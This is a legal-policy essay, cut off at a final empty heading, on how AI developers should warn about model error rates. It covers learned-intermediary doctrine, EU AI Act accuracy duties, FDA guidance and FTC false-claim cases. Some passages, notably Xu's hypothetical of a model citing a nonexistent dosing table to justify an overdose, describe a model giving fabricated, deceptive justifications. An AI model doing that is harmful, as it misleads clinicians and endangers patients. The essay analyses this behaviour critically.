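The bulk-supplier rule covers companies that deliver a raw material, such as solvent or sand, to a manufacturer that turns it into something else. The supplier cannot put a label on the finished product, so it may rely on a knowledgeable buyer to warn the people who will use it. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about asbestos, California's highest court required a supplier to show that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass on the warning.

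A developer that sells access to its model resembles a bulk supplier, because other companies build products on the model under their own names. Unlike a supplier of sand, which loses control of the sand on delivery, a developer that hosts its model handles every request made through a customer's product and can cut the customer off.

The most useful test for AI may come from *Feasel v. Tracker Marine* (2021), a Utah case about a boating accident. A driver and a passenger fell out of a fishing boat. The driver had not clipped on the cord that stops the engine, and the empty boat circled back and struck the passenger with its propeller. The manufacturers argued that warning the boat's buyer was enough. Utah's highest court said that whether it was enough depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances, and sent the case back for further proceedings. According to ALI's *The Institute in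 the Courts* (2022), the relevant factors include how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether a direct warning would be feasible and effective. The court also extended the learned-intermediary rule beyond medicine to any intermediary whose knowledge equals the supplier's, giving the example of an employer who passes warnings to employees.

On these factors, a developer has a good case for warning a competent business instead of everyone the business serves. A law firm that learns how often a model invents citations can require a junior lawyer to look up every cited case before a document leaves the office. A software company that learns the model often writes insecure login code can send all such code to a security engineer. Both businesses turn a general fact about the model into an instruction that one employee can carry out. Their clients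 don't need to know the error rate as long as someone follows the instruction.

Warning the deployer also helps because a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to list. The developer can describe what it tested and what it found, and each deployer can pick out the few limits that matter for its work. The deployer can then warn users when a limit is relevant, for example with a message that appears only when a doctor opens the chart of a child with kidney disease.

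### Whether the deployer can judge the model

The Utah court expected an intermediary to know as much as the supplier, but few hospitals know as much about a model as its developer does. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, explains that a doctor who disagrees with a medical AI system often cannot tell whether it has malfunctioned or has found a pattern that people miss, because nobody can trace how it reached its recommendation. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that judges may assume that the FDA has reviewed a device thoroughly and that the physician understood it, and may turn injured patients away even if both assumptions are wrong.

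Opacity alone does not defeat the case for warning doctors. They rely on trials that show how often a drug helps and harms, and a hospital could use a model the same way if it had good test results for patients like its own. The hospital is worse off than a doctor with a new drug mainly because nobody has to run such trials for most general-purpose models, and the next update may make the results obsolete.

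A harder problem arises when the model gives plausible but false reasons. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a paper with a special focus on paediatrics, Xu (2026) argues that when a model invents its evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure under realistic working conditions. On Xu's account, this reverses the assumption courts make under the learned-intermediary rule, that the clinician is better placed than the maker to check what the product delivers.

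Xu illustrates the point with an invented case. A hospital's model recommends an antibiotic dose for a six-month-old weighing 7 kilograms whose kidneys are starting to fail. The dose follows an adult pattern and is several times too high, but the model justifies it by citing a children's dosing table that does not exist. A hurried clinician approves the order, and the drug damages the baby's hearing and kidneys.

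The example supports a narrower conclusion than Xu's. The clinician could have caught the error by looking up the dose in a standard reference, and lacked only the time and a reason to be suspicious. The developer would not have caught it, because it was not reviewing that baby's chart, but it can test how often the model invents a source. The developer is therefore the right party to measure and disclose that rate, and the clinician is the right party to check the dose. If the developer does not disclose the rate, the clinician has less reason to check.

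Xu is more persuasive on whether anyone is checking the model's output. In another hypothetical case, clinic staff are supposed to review a chatbot's ratings of suicide risk but have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" ratings over the past year. Xu would treat that system as operating without human review. If clinicians accepted 99% of the suggestions from the model that gets one in eight children's doses wrong, they would reject only eight of every 800 doses. A hundred of those 800 would be wrong, so at least 92 wrong doses would go through. A hospital with figures like these has no working intermediary, and a developer that can see them is in much the same position as Wyeth was with the Texas clinic.

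A parent is even less able than a clinician to spot an invented dosing table, so the developer should not necessarily warn the parent instead. The Restatement's second clause would support such a warning when providers cannot reduce a risk, but if neither the clinician nor the parent can catch the error, it is better to change the system or stop using it for that task. Xu proposes a different division of liability, but acknowledges that it is untested. The developer would bear part of the liability if the output was false, deceptively supported and impractical to verify, and would be strictly liable if the system acted without meaningful review.

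### The defence lawyers' reply

Lawyers for drug makers have a serious answer to the decades-old criticism that busy doctors are poor intermediaries. In a 2026 defence of the rule, the law firm Reed Smith argues that a doctor fits the warning to the patient, whereas a remote manufacturer can only send everyone the same general information. The firm quotes a Kentucky decision to the effect that patients who receive a list of scores of possible side effects may become frightened and refuse treatment they need. It also quotes a 1987 federal appeals court decision in a case with evidence of careless supervision by doctors. The judges doubted that warning patients would make careless doctors more careful, and thought it would probably just cause confusion.

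Reed Smith is an advocate for the rule, and one of its lawyers, who blogs as Bexis, has claimed a part in persuading six state supreme courts to adopt or reaffirm it. But the reply works well for a hospital's AI tool. If the developer notified every patient that the hospital's records system makes errors in one in eight children's doses, parents could not tell whether their own child's dose was wrong, or whether a pharmacist had already corrected it. Some might refuse a correct dose of a drug that their child urgently needed.

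Reed Smith also argues that only the doctor can explain the risks of "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved, because drug makers can say little about these uses. It cites estimates that between 21% and 50% of all prescriptions are off-label. Nearly every use of a general-purpose model is off-label in a loose sense, because the developer has not tested the model for that exact job. That strengthens the case for involving the deployer, who at least knows what the job is. But drug makers stay silent about off-label uses partly because of FDA rules, and no such rules stop a model's developer from disclosing what it knows.

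The defence lawyers also assume that the intermediary is on the patient's side. Doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose their licences for neglecting those duties. A company that sells a chatbot app has no comparable obligation, and it would lose customers if it displayed a prominent notice that the app is often wrong. Under Utah's factors, the company is therefore much less likely than a doctor to pass the warning on.

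### Who reads the advice first

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish medical AI that advises a clinician from medical AI that advises the patient directly. When a tool in the hospital's records system flags a drug interaction and the doctor decides what to do, the learned-intermediary rule may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. When a chatbot advises the patient directly, the reason for that protection disappears. They consider it unsettled whether strict liability, negligence or some other theory will then apply to the developer.

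Etkin and Joralemon give the example of a researcher who asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid-19 treatment Paxlovid with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure. The study appeared in 2024, so it is a poor guide to how often today's models make this mistake, but it does show why the clinician's position matters. A prescriber would recognise the danger, they write, whereas a patient at home would probably take both drugs. In a survey of 2,406 American adults, also from 2024, about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it.

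A patient's doctor often does not know that the patient has consulted a chatbot, which weakens any argument by the developer that the doctor who prescribed the verapamil is still an intermediary. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians, 29% said that no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon want clinicians to ask about it routinely, and they expect that failing to ask may one day count as malpractice. That duty would be the doctor's own and would not relieve the developer of any responsibility. Asking also cannot prevent the harm if the patient stopped taking the drug months earlier.

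### One model in two settings

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gets one in eight doses for small children wrong, overlooks kidney results in scanned documents, and sometimes cites sources that don't exist. A hospital builds the model into its records system, and a start-up uses it to run an advice app for parents.

| Who needs to know | Hospital records system | Parents' app |
|---|---|---|
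| The deployer | All three limitations, with error rates, test conditions and model version | The same |
| A professional user | Which doses and kidney results to check, shown on the ordering screen | Nobody in this role |
| The parent | The risks of the treatment, from the clinician | The dosing error rate and what to do about it, on the screen beside the answer |

A hospital cannot build a safeguard around the sentence "this model can make mistakes", so the developer must tell it more. EU law already requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers information about accuracy. If the hospital adds its own instructions and documents to the model, or trains it further, the developer's error rates may no longer hold. Xu notes that such changes might also shift legal responsibility towards the hospital. The hospital should therefore test the model on its own records and tell its clinicians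 what it finds. The clinician should still tell the parent about the antibiotic's risks. It is unsettled whether the clinician must also say that an AI system suggested the dose, though at least one law firm advises its clients to disclose their use of AI.

The developer owes the parent no separate notice as long as clinicians actually review the doses. That would change if the hospital began sending the model's dosing instructions straight to families after discharge. If the developer knew or should have known of the practice, it would have to warn those families or make the hospital warn them, as Wyeth should have done for Anita Reyes's parents.

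Nobody reviews the app's answer before the parent acts on it. A wrong dose can kill an infant, and the start-up has a commercial reason to play down the danger. But the developer can easily reach the parent by making a notice a condition of access to the model and checking that it appears. The notice might read: "This app gets about one in eight medicine doses for small children wrong. Ask a pharmacist before giving any." It should leave out information about scanned documents, which would only distract a parent who has none. If the developer learns that the start-up has removed the notice and keeps supplying the model anyway, it can no longer claim that it reasonably relies on the start-up. If the developer runs the app itself, as OpenAI runs ChatGPT, it has no deployer to rely on and must warn the parent directly.

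The start-up might hire a doctor to approve the app's answers and then argue that parents have a learned intermediary. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on what the doctor does. A doctor who reads the child's history and can change the dose exercises the kind of judgment that courts had in mind. But if the doctor approves 600 answers an hour, each gets six seconds, hardly more individual attention than Anita Reyes received at the clinic.

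## The case for a statement of limits prescribed by regulators

A modern American drug label has a section on use in children. If the maker has not shown that the drug is safe and effective for them, FDA rules generally dictate the wording: "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A doctor knows where to find that sentence on any label, and a maker that has run no trials in children cannot leave that out. Supporters of a prescribed statement argue that AI systems should carry something similar. A developer that had never tested its chatbot on questions about rare metabolic disorders would have to disclose that in the statement.

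Lawsuits are a slow way to get such a line written. Scott Winters sued a year after he fell ill and is apparently still waiting for a ruling. A verdict for him would establish that OpenAI's label was inadequate but not what wording would be adequate, and another jury could find the same label adequate. A regulator can settle the wording before anyone gets hurt and apply it to every company. Fixed headings would also let a hospital compare two products, which is hard when each developer picks its own tests.

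### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to prescribing such a statement. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, law enforcement or emergency triage. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The provider may be the model's developer or a start-up that sells an app built on someone else's model.

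Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must state the level of accuracy that deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. They must also describe foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. "When appropriate", they must report performance for particular groups of people. The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers to declare which accuracy metrics they used.

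Suppose the hospital dosing tool from the earlier example counts as a high-risk medical device. Its provider would have to state how accurate the tool is and disclose that it overlooks kidney results in scanned documents. The provider would probably also have to report results for small children separately, because an average over all patients could hide that one in eight of their doses is wrong. These duties would apply whether or not the tool had injured anyone.

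A parent would not receive the Article 13 instructions, because those go to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to give companies that build it into their products enough information to "have a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. But the minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, are mostly technical: the model's intended tasks, size, input formats, licence and training data. The list has no entry for accuracy or error rates. A developer could complete every item without mentioning children's doses, though a regulator might object that this did not give a good understanding of the model's limitations. The developer must also document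 its test results, but has to give that document only to regulators who ask for it. Openly released models are exempt from both duties unless they pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

That gap could hurt a hospital that adapts a general chatbot for emergency triage. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the provider's duties, including the duty to declare accuracy. The original provider must provide information to help, unless it clearly ruled out such a change in advance. The hospital could therefore be responsible for an accuracy statement without having the test results needed to write it.

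Article 50, by contrast, requires the provider of a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also covers the marking of AI-generated content, but it does not require anyone to say how often the system is wrong. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this notice will help people "calibrate their trust in the content", but the notice can do so only for people who already know how reliable such systems are. Winters would have learned nothing from it, because he already knew that he was talking to ChatGPT.

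| Provision | Information required | Who receives it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy, the metrics used and the circumstances that affect it | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 53 | A model's capabilities and limitations | Businesses building on a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market |
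| Article 50 | That the person is dealing with an AI | People who interact with the system | 2 August 2026 |

### The delay

The duties that would reveal the most about unreliability do not apply yet. The accuracy statement for Annex III uses was due on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law took effect that delayed it by 16 months and gave regulated products an extra year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many of those standards are still in development.

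Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without the new instructions until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could buy a dosing tool in 2029 and receive no Article 13 statement because another hospital bought the same tool in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without a design change.

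This weakens the complaint that lawsuits come late. For medical devices, the first mandatory accuracy statement will come four years after the Act's entry into force, and Winters may well have a verdict by then. The regulator's advantage is that the statement, once required, will cover every new high-risk system on the market, including those whose victims would never have sued.

### The FDA and the clinician's review

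In the United States, the FDA reviews many medical devices, including their labelling, before sale. It issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency wants clear labelling that explains what the AI does and what its limits are. In the draft, the FDA also suggests putting information about risks on the screen or in alerts, so that people see it when they need it. But the draft is not binding, and the FDA has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

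In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals decide on care, from the definition of a device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software qualifies for the exclusion. The agency published the guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January. To qualify, software must work from ordinary medical information and not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also advise a professional, who must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

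Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a consulting firm, sets out what the FDA recommends for meeting that last condition. The maker should explain in plain language how it developed and tested the software, what data it used and what its clinical studies found. Clinicians should be able to see which patient groups the maker did not test the software on, and for which groups the results varied widely. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data in a patient's record. The FDA does not think a clinician can review the basis for an urgent recommendation, because time is too short and people under pressure rely more on automated suggestions.

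This amounts to a prescribed statement of limits, addressed to someone trained to use it. But software that meets the conditions is not a device, so the FDA does not check the statement before clinicians rely on it. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency also relaxed its policy in January and will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past prescriptions.

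Xu's hypothetical model, which cited an invented table to justify an infant's antibiotic dose, shows how this approach could fail. A clinician who sees the citation may believe they have reviewed the basis for the dose. Such a model should not qualify for the exclusion, since the FDA expects recommendations to rest on sources the clinician can identify and understand. But the maker initially decides whether its own product qualifies.

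Software that advises patients directly is not excluded and can still be a medical device, depending largely on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, so the company can argue that it does not sell a device, even though many people use the chatbot as one. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk apps.

### Three state laws

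California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their assessment of "catastrophic risk".

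SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be capable of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A chatbot that gave 125,000 wrong doses a month could injure far more than 50 children and still fall outside the definition, because each injury would be a separate incident and bad medical advice is not on the list. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, so a developer that exaggerated its model's medical accuracy would not violate the law.

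New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, both as passed and as amended, also does not require a developer to say how often its model gets everyday questions wrong. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes much like those in California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

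Colorado's AI Act came closer to addressing ordinary unreliability. As passed in 2024, it covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and health care. Its duty of care concerned only algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. A hiring tool that misjudged everyone equally badly would not have breached that duty. But the Act also required developers to give deployers documentation of a system's "known or reasonably foreseeable limitations", including risks of discrimination. The word "including" implies that the documentation had to cover other weaknesses too.

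Even so, an applicant whom the tool rejected could not have used that clause directly, because the developer owed the documentation to the deployer and only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act. The legislature also postponed the Act's start from February 2026, and Etkin and Joralemon gave the new date as 30 June 2026.

### Who checks the number, and which number

A prescribed form can force a company to enter an accuracy figure, but someone has to check whether the figure is true. For most high-risk uses under the EU Act, the provider assesses its own compliance. In Annex III, only biometric uses, such as face recognition, can currently require an outside assessor. A company selling software that ranks job applicants can run its own tests, write its own accuracy statement and certify that the statement meets the rules, though government inspectors can challenge it later. For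 medical devices, existing law often gives independent assessors a role, so a hospital would have better grounds for trusting the figures on its dosing tool.

The choice of metric can mislead a hospital even if the figure is correct. Imagine two triage systems, each tested on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have an emergency. One system misses 25 of the emergencies and judges everyone else correctly, so it is 97.5% accurate. The other catches all 50 but wrongly marks 100 others as urgent, so it is 90% accurate. On a form with one box for "accuracy", the system that misses half the emergencies would look better. A useful form would have separate boxes for missed emergencies and false alarms.

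Article 15 requires providers to declare the "relevant" metrics but does not specify them, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines how hard the Act's requirements will be to apply in light of recent research, to inform the standards and measurement methods that are still missing.

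Experts could agree on what to count for triage, at least, but a general-purpose model has no single job, and an overall score would hide its worst failures. Suppose that questions about children's doses make up one in every hundred on a broad test, and a model gets one in eight of them wrong. Fixing the problem completely would raise the model's total score by only an eighth of a percentage point. A regulator could instead prescribe separate tests for a few common and dangerous tasks, including medicine for children, and require a plain "not tested" for any test the developer skipped. This would copy the best feature of the drug label without requiring anyone to list every use of a chatbot. The regulator would have to keep some test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass.

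Figures also go out of date. A developer may update its model within weeks, and a tool's performance can drift even without an update, for example if a hospital buys a scanner that produces different images. The FDA's partial remedy is the "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version of this policy to 18 August 2025. Article 13 similarly requires the instructions to list any changes the provider planned at the outset.

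Such plans suit a company that retrains a single imaging tool on a schedule. They work less well for developers of general-purpose models, because an update meant to improve a model's coding might also change its answers about medicine, a change the developer could hardly have included in a plan. The practical alternative is to repeat the prescribed tests on every release, which is feasible if there are few tests.

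### Whether compliance should protect a company from suit

A developer that fills in the official form correctly can fairly argue that courts should treat that as enough. If a jury can still hold it liable when it used the regulator's exact words, it will add further warnings to protect itself, and the form will no longer be short or uniform. Under the usual rule in US product liability law, though, compliance with a safety regulation counts in the company's favour but doesn't decide the case, and the AI LEAD Act would keep that rule. An American form would also have to respect the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive lets a court presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule.

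Federal law sometimes blocks, or "preempts", state claims about medical products, and the Supreme Court's decisions give some idea of when this is justified. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred claims over a heart catheter that had burst inside a patient. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, which took the agency an average of about 1,200 hours per application. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that went through a quicker review, in which the FDA spent an average of about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the part was equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI-enabled devices have gone through the quicker review.

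*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the closest precedent for a dispute about wording. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with a nausea drug using a method that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. The Supreme Court upheld her award because the maker could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. It added that drug makers know more about their products than the agency does, especially about risks that emerge after release. An AI developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, so its knowledge advantage over its regulator is even greater.

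These cases support protecting a company only to the extent that an independent party has examined its statement. An accuracy figure that a provider measures and certifies itself has had even less outside scrutiny than the part in *Lohr*. Makers of decision-support software that falls outside the FDA's definition of a device avoid the review, but they would also have no claim to protection under *Riegel*, because the statute behind that decision covers only devices.

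Colorado's 2024 Act offered a more modest kind of protection. If the attorney general sued a developer that had met the Act's requirements, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. A similar presumption could protect developers that use a prescribed statement, if it ended when the developer learned of a failure the statement left out. A developer that had truthfully reported one wrong dose in eight could then rely on the presumption until its own tests showed that an update had raised the rate to one in four.

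## The case that the law against false claims is enough

A duty to warn, or to fill in a regulator's form, makes a company speak. On a narrower view, companies should only have to answer for what they choose to say. ACT, a trade association for app developers, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2026 that existing law should apply when a company materially misrepresents an AI product's accuracy or its suitability for a task. It also wanted the FTC to prove each case with specific evidence. Under such a rule, a developer that found its chatbot got one in eight children's doses wrong would not have to disclose this, as long as it did not suggest that the chatbot was good with doses.

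A law against false claims avoids some of the hardest problems with the broader duties. Nobody has to list a chatbot's possible uses or decide in advance which tests matter, because the company picks the claim and a court compares it with the evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom also argued, in separate 1981 papers, that if the law punishes lies, the company with the best product will publish its results without being required to. The next best will then publish too, so that buyers don't group it with the rest, and eventually buyers will assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

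### Deception and negligent misrepresentation

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC announced in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the claim fooled anyone, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. The company's motive is also irrelevant, according to *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). An advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without running any tests therefore breaks the law even if later tests confirm the figure.

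Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but states have their own consumer protection laws, many of which let customers sue. Courts also recognise a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business dealings is liable for the money they lose by justifiably relying on it. This claim can cover some of the financial losses that product liability law leaves out. Another section of the Restatement covers careless misinformation that leads to physical injury. In either case, the claimant has to prove more than the FTC does, including that they reasonably relied on the statement.

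### Half-truths and silence

Leaving something out can break these rules if it makes what the company has said misleading. Suppose a developer advertises that its chatbot answers 95% of medical questions correctly, knowing that it gets one in eight children's doses wrong. The 95% figure may be true, but a parent would assume it applied to questions about children. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a party to a business deal must disclose whatever it knows is needed to keep a partial statement from misleading the other side. It must also correct an earlier statement that new information has made misleading, so a developer whose update doubled its chatbot's error rate would have to tell a customer who was relying on the old figure before the customer signed a contract.

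In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about what companies must tell investors, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a central securities-fraud rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions, where a company says nothing at all. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. A developer that publishes no medical figures and never advertises its chatbot for medicine is similarly making a pure omission.

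The FTC made a similar distinction in *International Harvester* (1984), but the company still lost. International Harvester had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when a driver loosened the fuel cap, and it had not properly explained the danger to farmers. The FTC decided that this silence was not deceptive, partly because the accidents were so rare that the tractors were still fit for ordinary use. But it found the silence unfair, because farmers suffered serious injuries that they could not reasonably have avoided and that a better warning could have prevented at little cost. Section 5 forbids unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so it contains something close to a duty to warn, though an injured person cannot enforce it.

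### Workado, DoNotPay and Pieces

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the tool was about 53% accurate when tested on non-academic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The final order, which the FTC approved 3–0 in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that what counts as such evidence for an AI system is still unsettled, but that it will probably include information about how the company trained and tested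 the model.

Workado's false claim hid that its tool was close to guessing on its marketing customers' text. If the tool really was 98% accurate on academic essays, Workado could have advertised that, and those customers would have known to look elsewhere. But it could also have stayed within the law by dropping the number, which would have left them with no sign of the limitation.

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC had no error rate for the service but did not need one to challenge this claim. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC says its final order, approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and send past subscribers a notice about the limitations of those features.

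In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, concluded that this was probably inaccurate, but did not publish a figure of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its number and paid no penalty.

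The evidence against Pieces is therefore weaker than the evidence against Workado. Still, the claim was very hard to support. To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on which errors the company counts as severe. The settlement addresses both problems by requiring Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any such metric, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell its customers about the known limitations of its products, including risks to patients from inaccurate output.

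The last requirement closely resembles the duty that defenders of the narrower rule say is unnecessary. DoNotPay also had to disclose limitations. But both companies had first attracted attention by making strong claims about their products, and a rival that made no claims would not have faced such an order.

### When the claim reaches a patient through a doctor

A developer whose accuracy claim reached a patient through a doctor might invoke the learned-intermediary rule. A company tried this in *Swieczkowski v. BillionToOne* (August 2025), but a federal court in Illinois rejected the argument, though only at the pleading stage.

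BillionToOne made a prescription-only prenatal test that screened for trisomy 18, a fatal chromosomal disorder. According to Meadowcroft, a lawyer at the firm Dechert, the parents of a baby who was born with the disorder and later died alleged that the company had told their doctor in its marketing materials that the test had a sensitivity of 99.9%, meaning it detected 999 of every 1,000 affected pregnancies. Their own test result had put the risk at less than 1 in 10,000. The parents say this risk figure was false because it ignored the chance of a false negative, which the company had allegedly found in its own study to be much higher than 1 in 10,000. They also say that such a figure made a screening test look like a diagnosis.

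The first of these allegations is weaker than it sounds, because the share of affected pregnancies a test misses is different from the risk that remains after a negative result. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 pregnancies are affected and a test misses 5% of them. About 99,900 pregnancies would test negative and five of those would be affected, a risk of roughly 1 in 20,000. A company could truthfully report a risk of "less than 1 in 10,000" after a negative result even though its test missed one affected pregnancy in twenty. The parents would have to show that BillionToOne calculated the risk wrongly, or that a reasonable reader would have misunderstood the figure. An AI developer that reports a low overall error rate could face the same dispute.

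BillionToOne argued that doctors already know the limits of screening tests. The court replied that the company had cited no Illinois decision applying the learned-intermediary rule to the state's consumer fraud law. It also noted that the parents were complaining about a false statement, not a dangerous product. Meadowcroft calls that distinction "a legal fiction" and says the court overlooked Illinois decisions that had applied the rule to such claims. Meadowcroft also argues that patients rely on their doctor's judgment instead of the maker's marketing. That argument is persuasive if the doctor knew the true figure, but if the maker gave the doctor a wrong one, the doctor's training may not have been enough to correct it.

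Alabama's highest court treated negligence and fraud claims differently in *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023). HeartWise's software had reported normal heart test results for a man who died several days later of a congenital heart defect. Kaplan and Pallier (2025) explain in *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* that the negligence claim against HeartWise failed because the clinic's physicians had kept the final say on diagnosis. But the court revived the fraud claims. If other courts agree, a developer that hands responsibility for decisions to a hospital could still face fraud claims over what it said about its software.

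### Changes at the FTC

The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI companies. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. It decided the complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act. An official said the FTC should not condemn a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That reasoning does not apply to cases like Workado's, because Workado made the false claim itself.

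In July 2026 the FTC published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. It mainly targets companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards ideological goals, but it also covers ordinary mistakes. On these it comes very close to the view that a rule against false claims is enough. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC thinks that hallucinations caused by technological limits do not in themselves raise a problem under section 5, but misrepresenting how often they occur may. The FTC would also give little weight to a disclosure "buried in terms of service" if the company's marketing left the opposite impression.

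Twenty-one attorneys general objected in a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They warned that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations, which would make any that remain the result of design choices. Their concern already has some basis, because a developer can train a model to attempt more questions or decline more of them, which affects how many wrong answers people see. The FTC appears not to have adopted a final version yet.

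The proposal also argues that section 5 may override some state AI laws, and it singles out Colorado's AI Act, which Colorado repealed and replaced in May 2026. Sayyed, a former FTC official, doubts there is a conflict, since a company can follow a state law and tell its users so. Congress or another federal agency might still override state laws. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* reports that the executive order behind the proposal also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

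### The state suits against OpenAI

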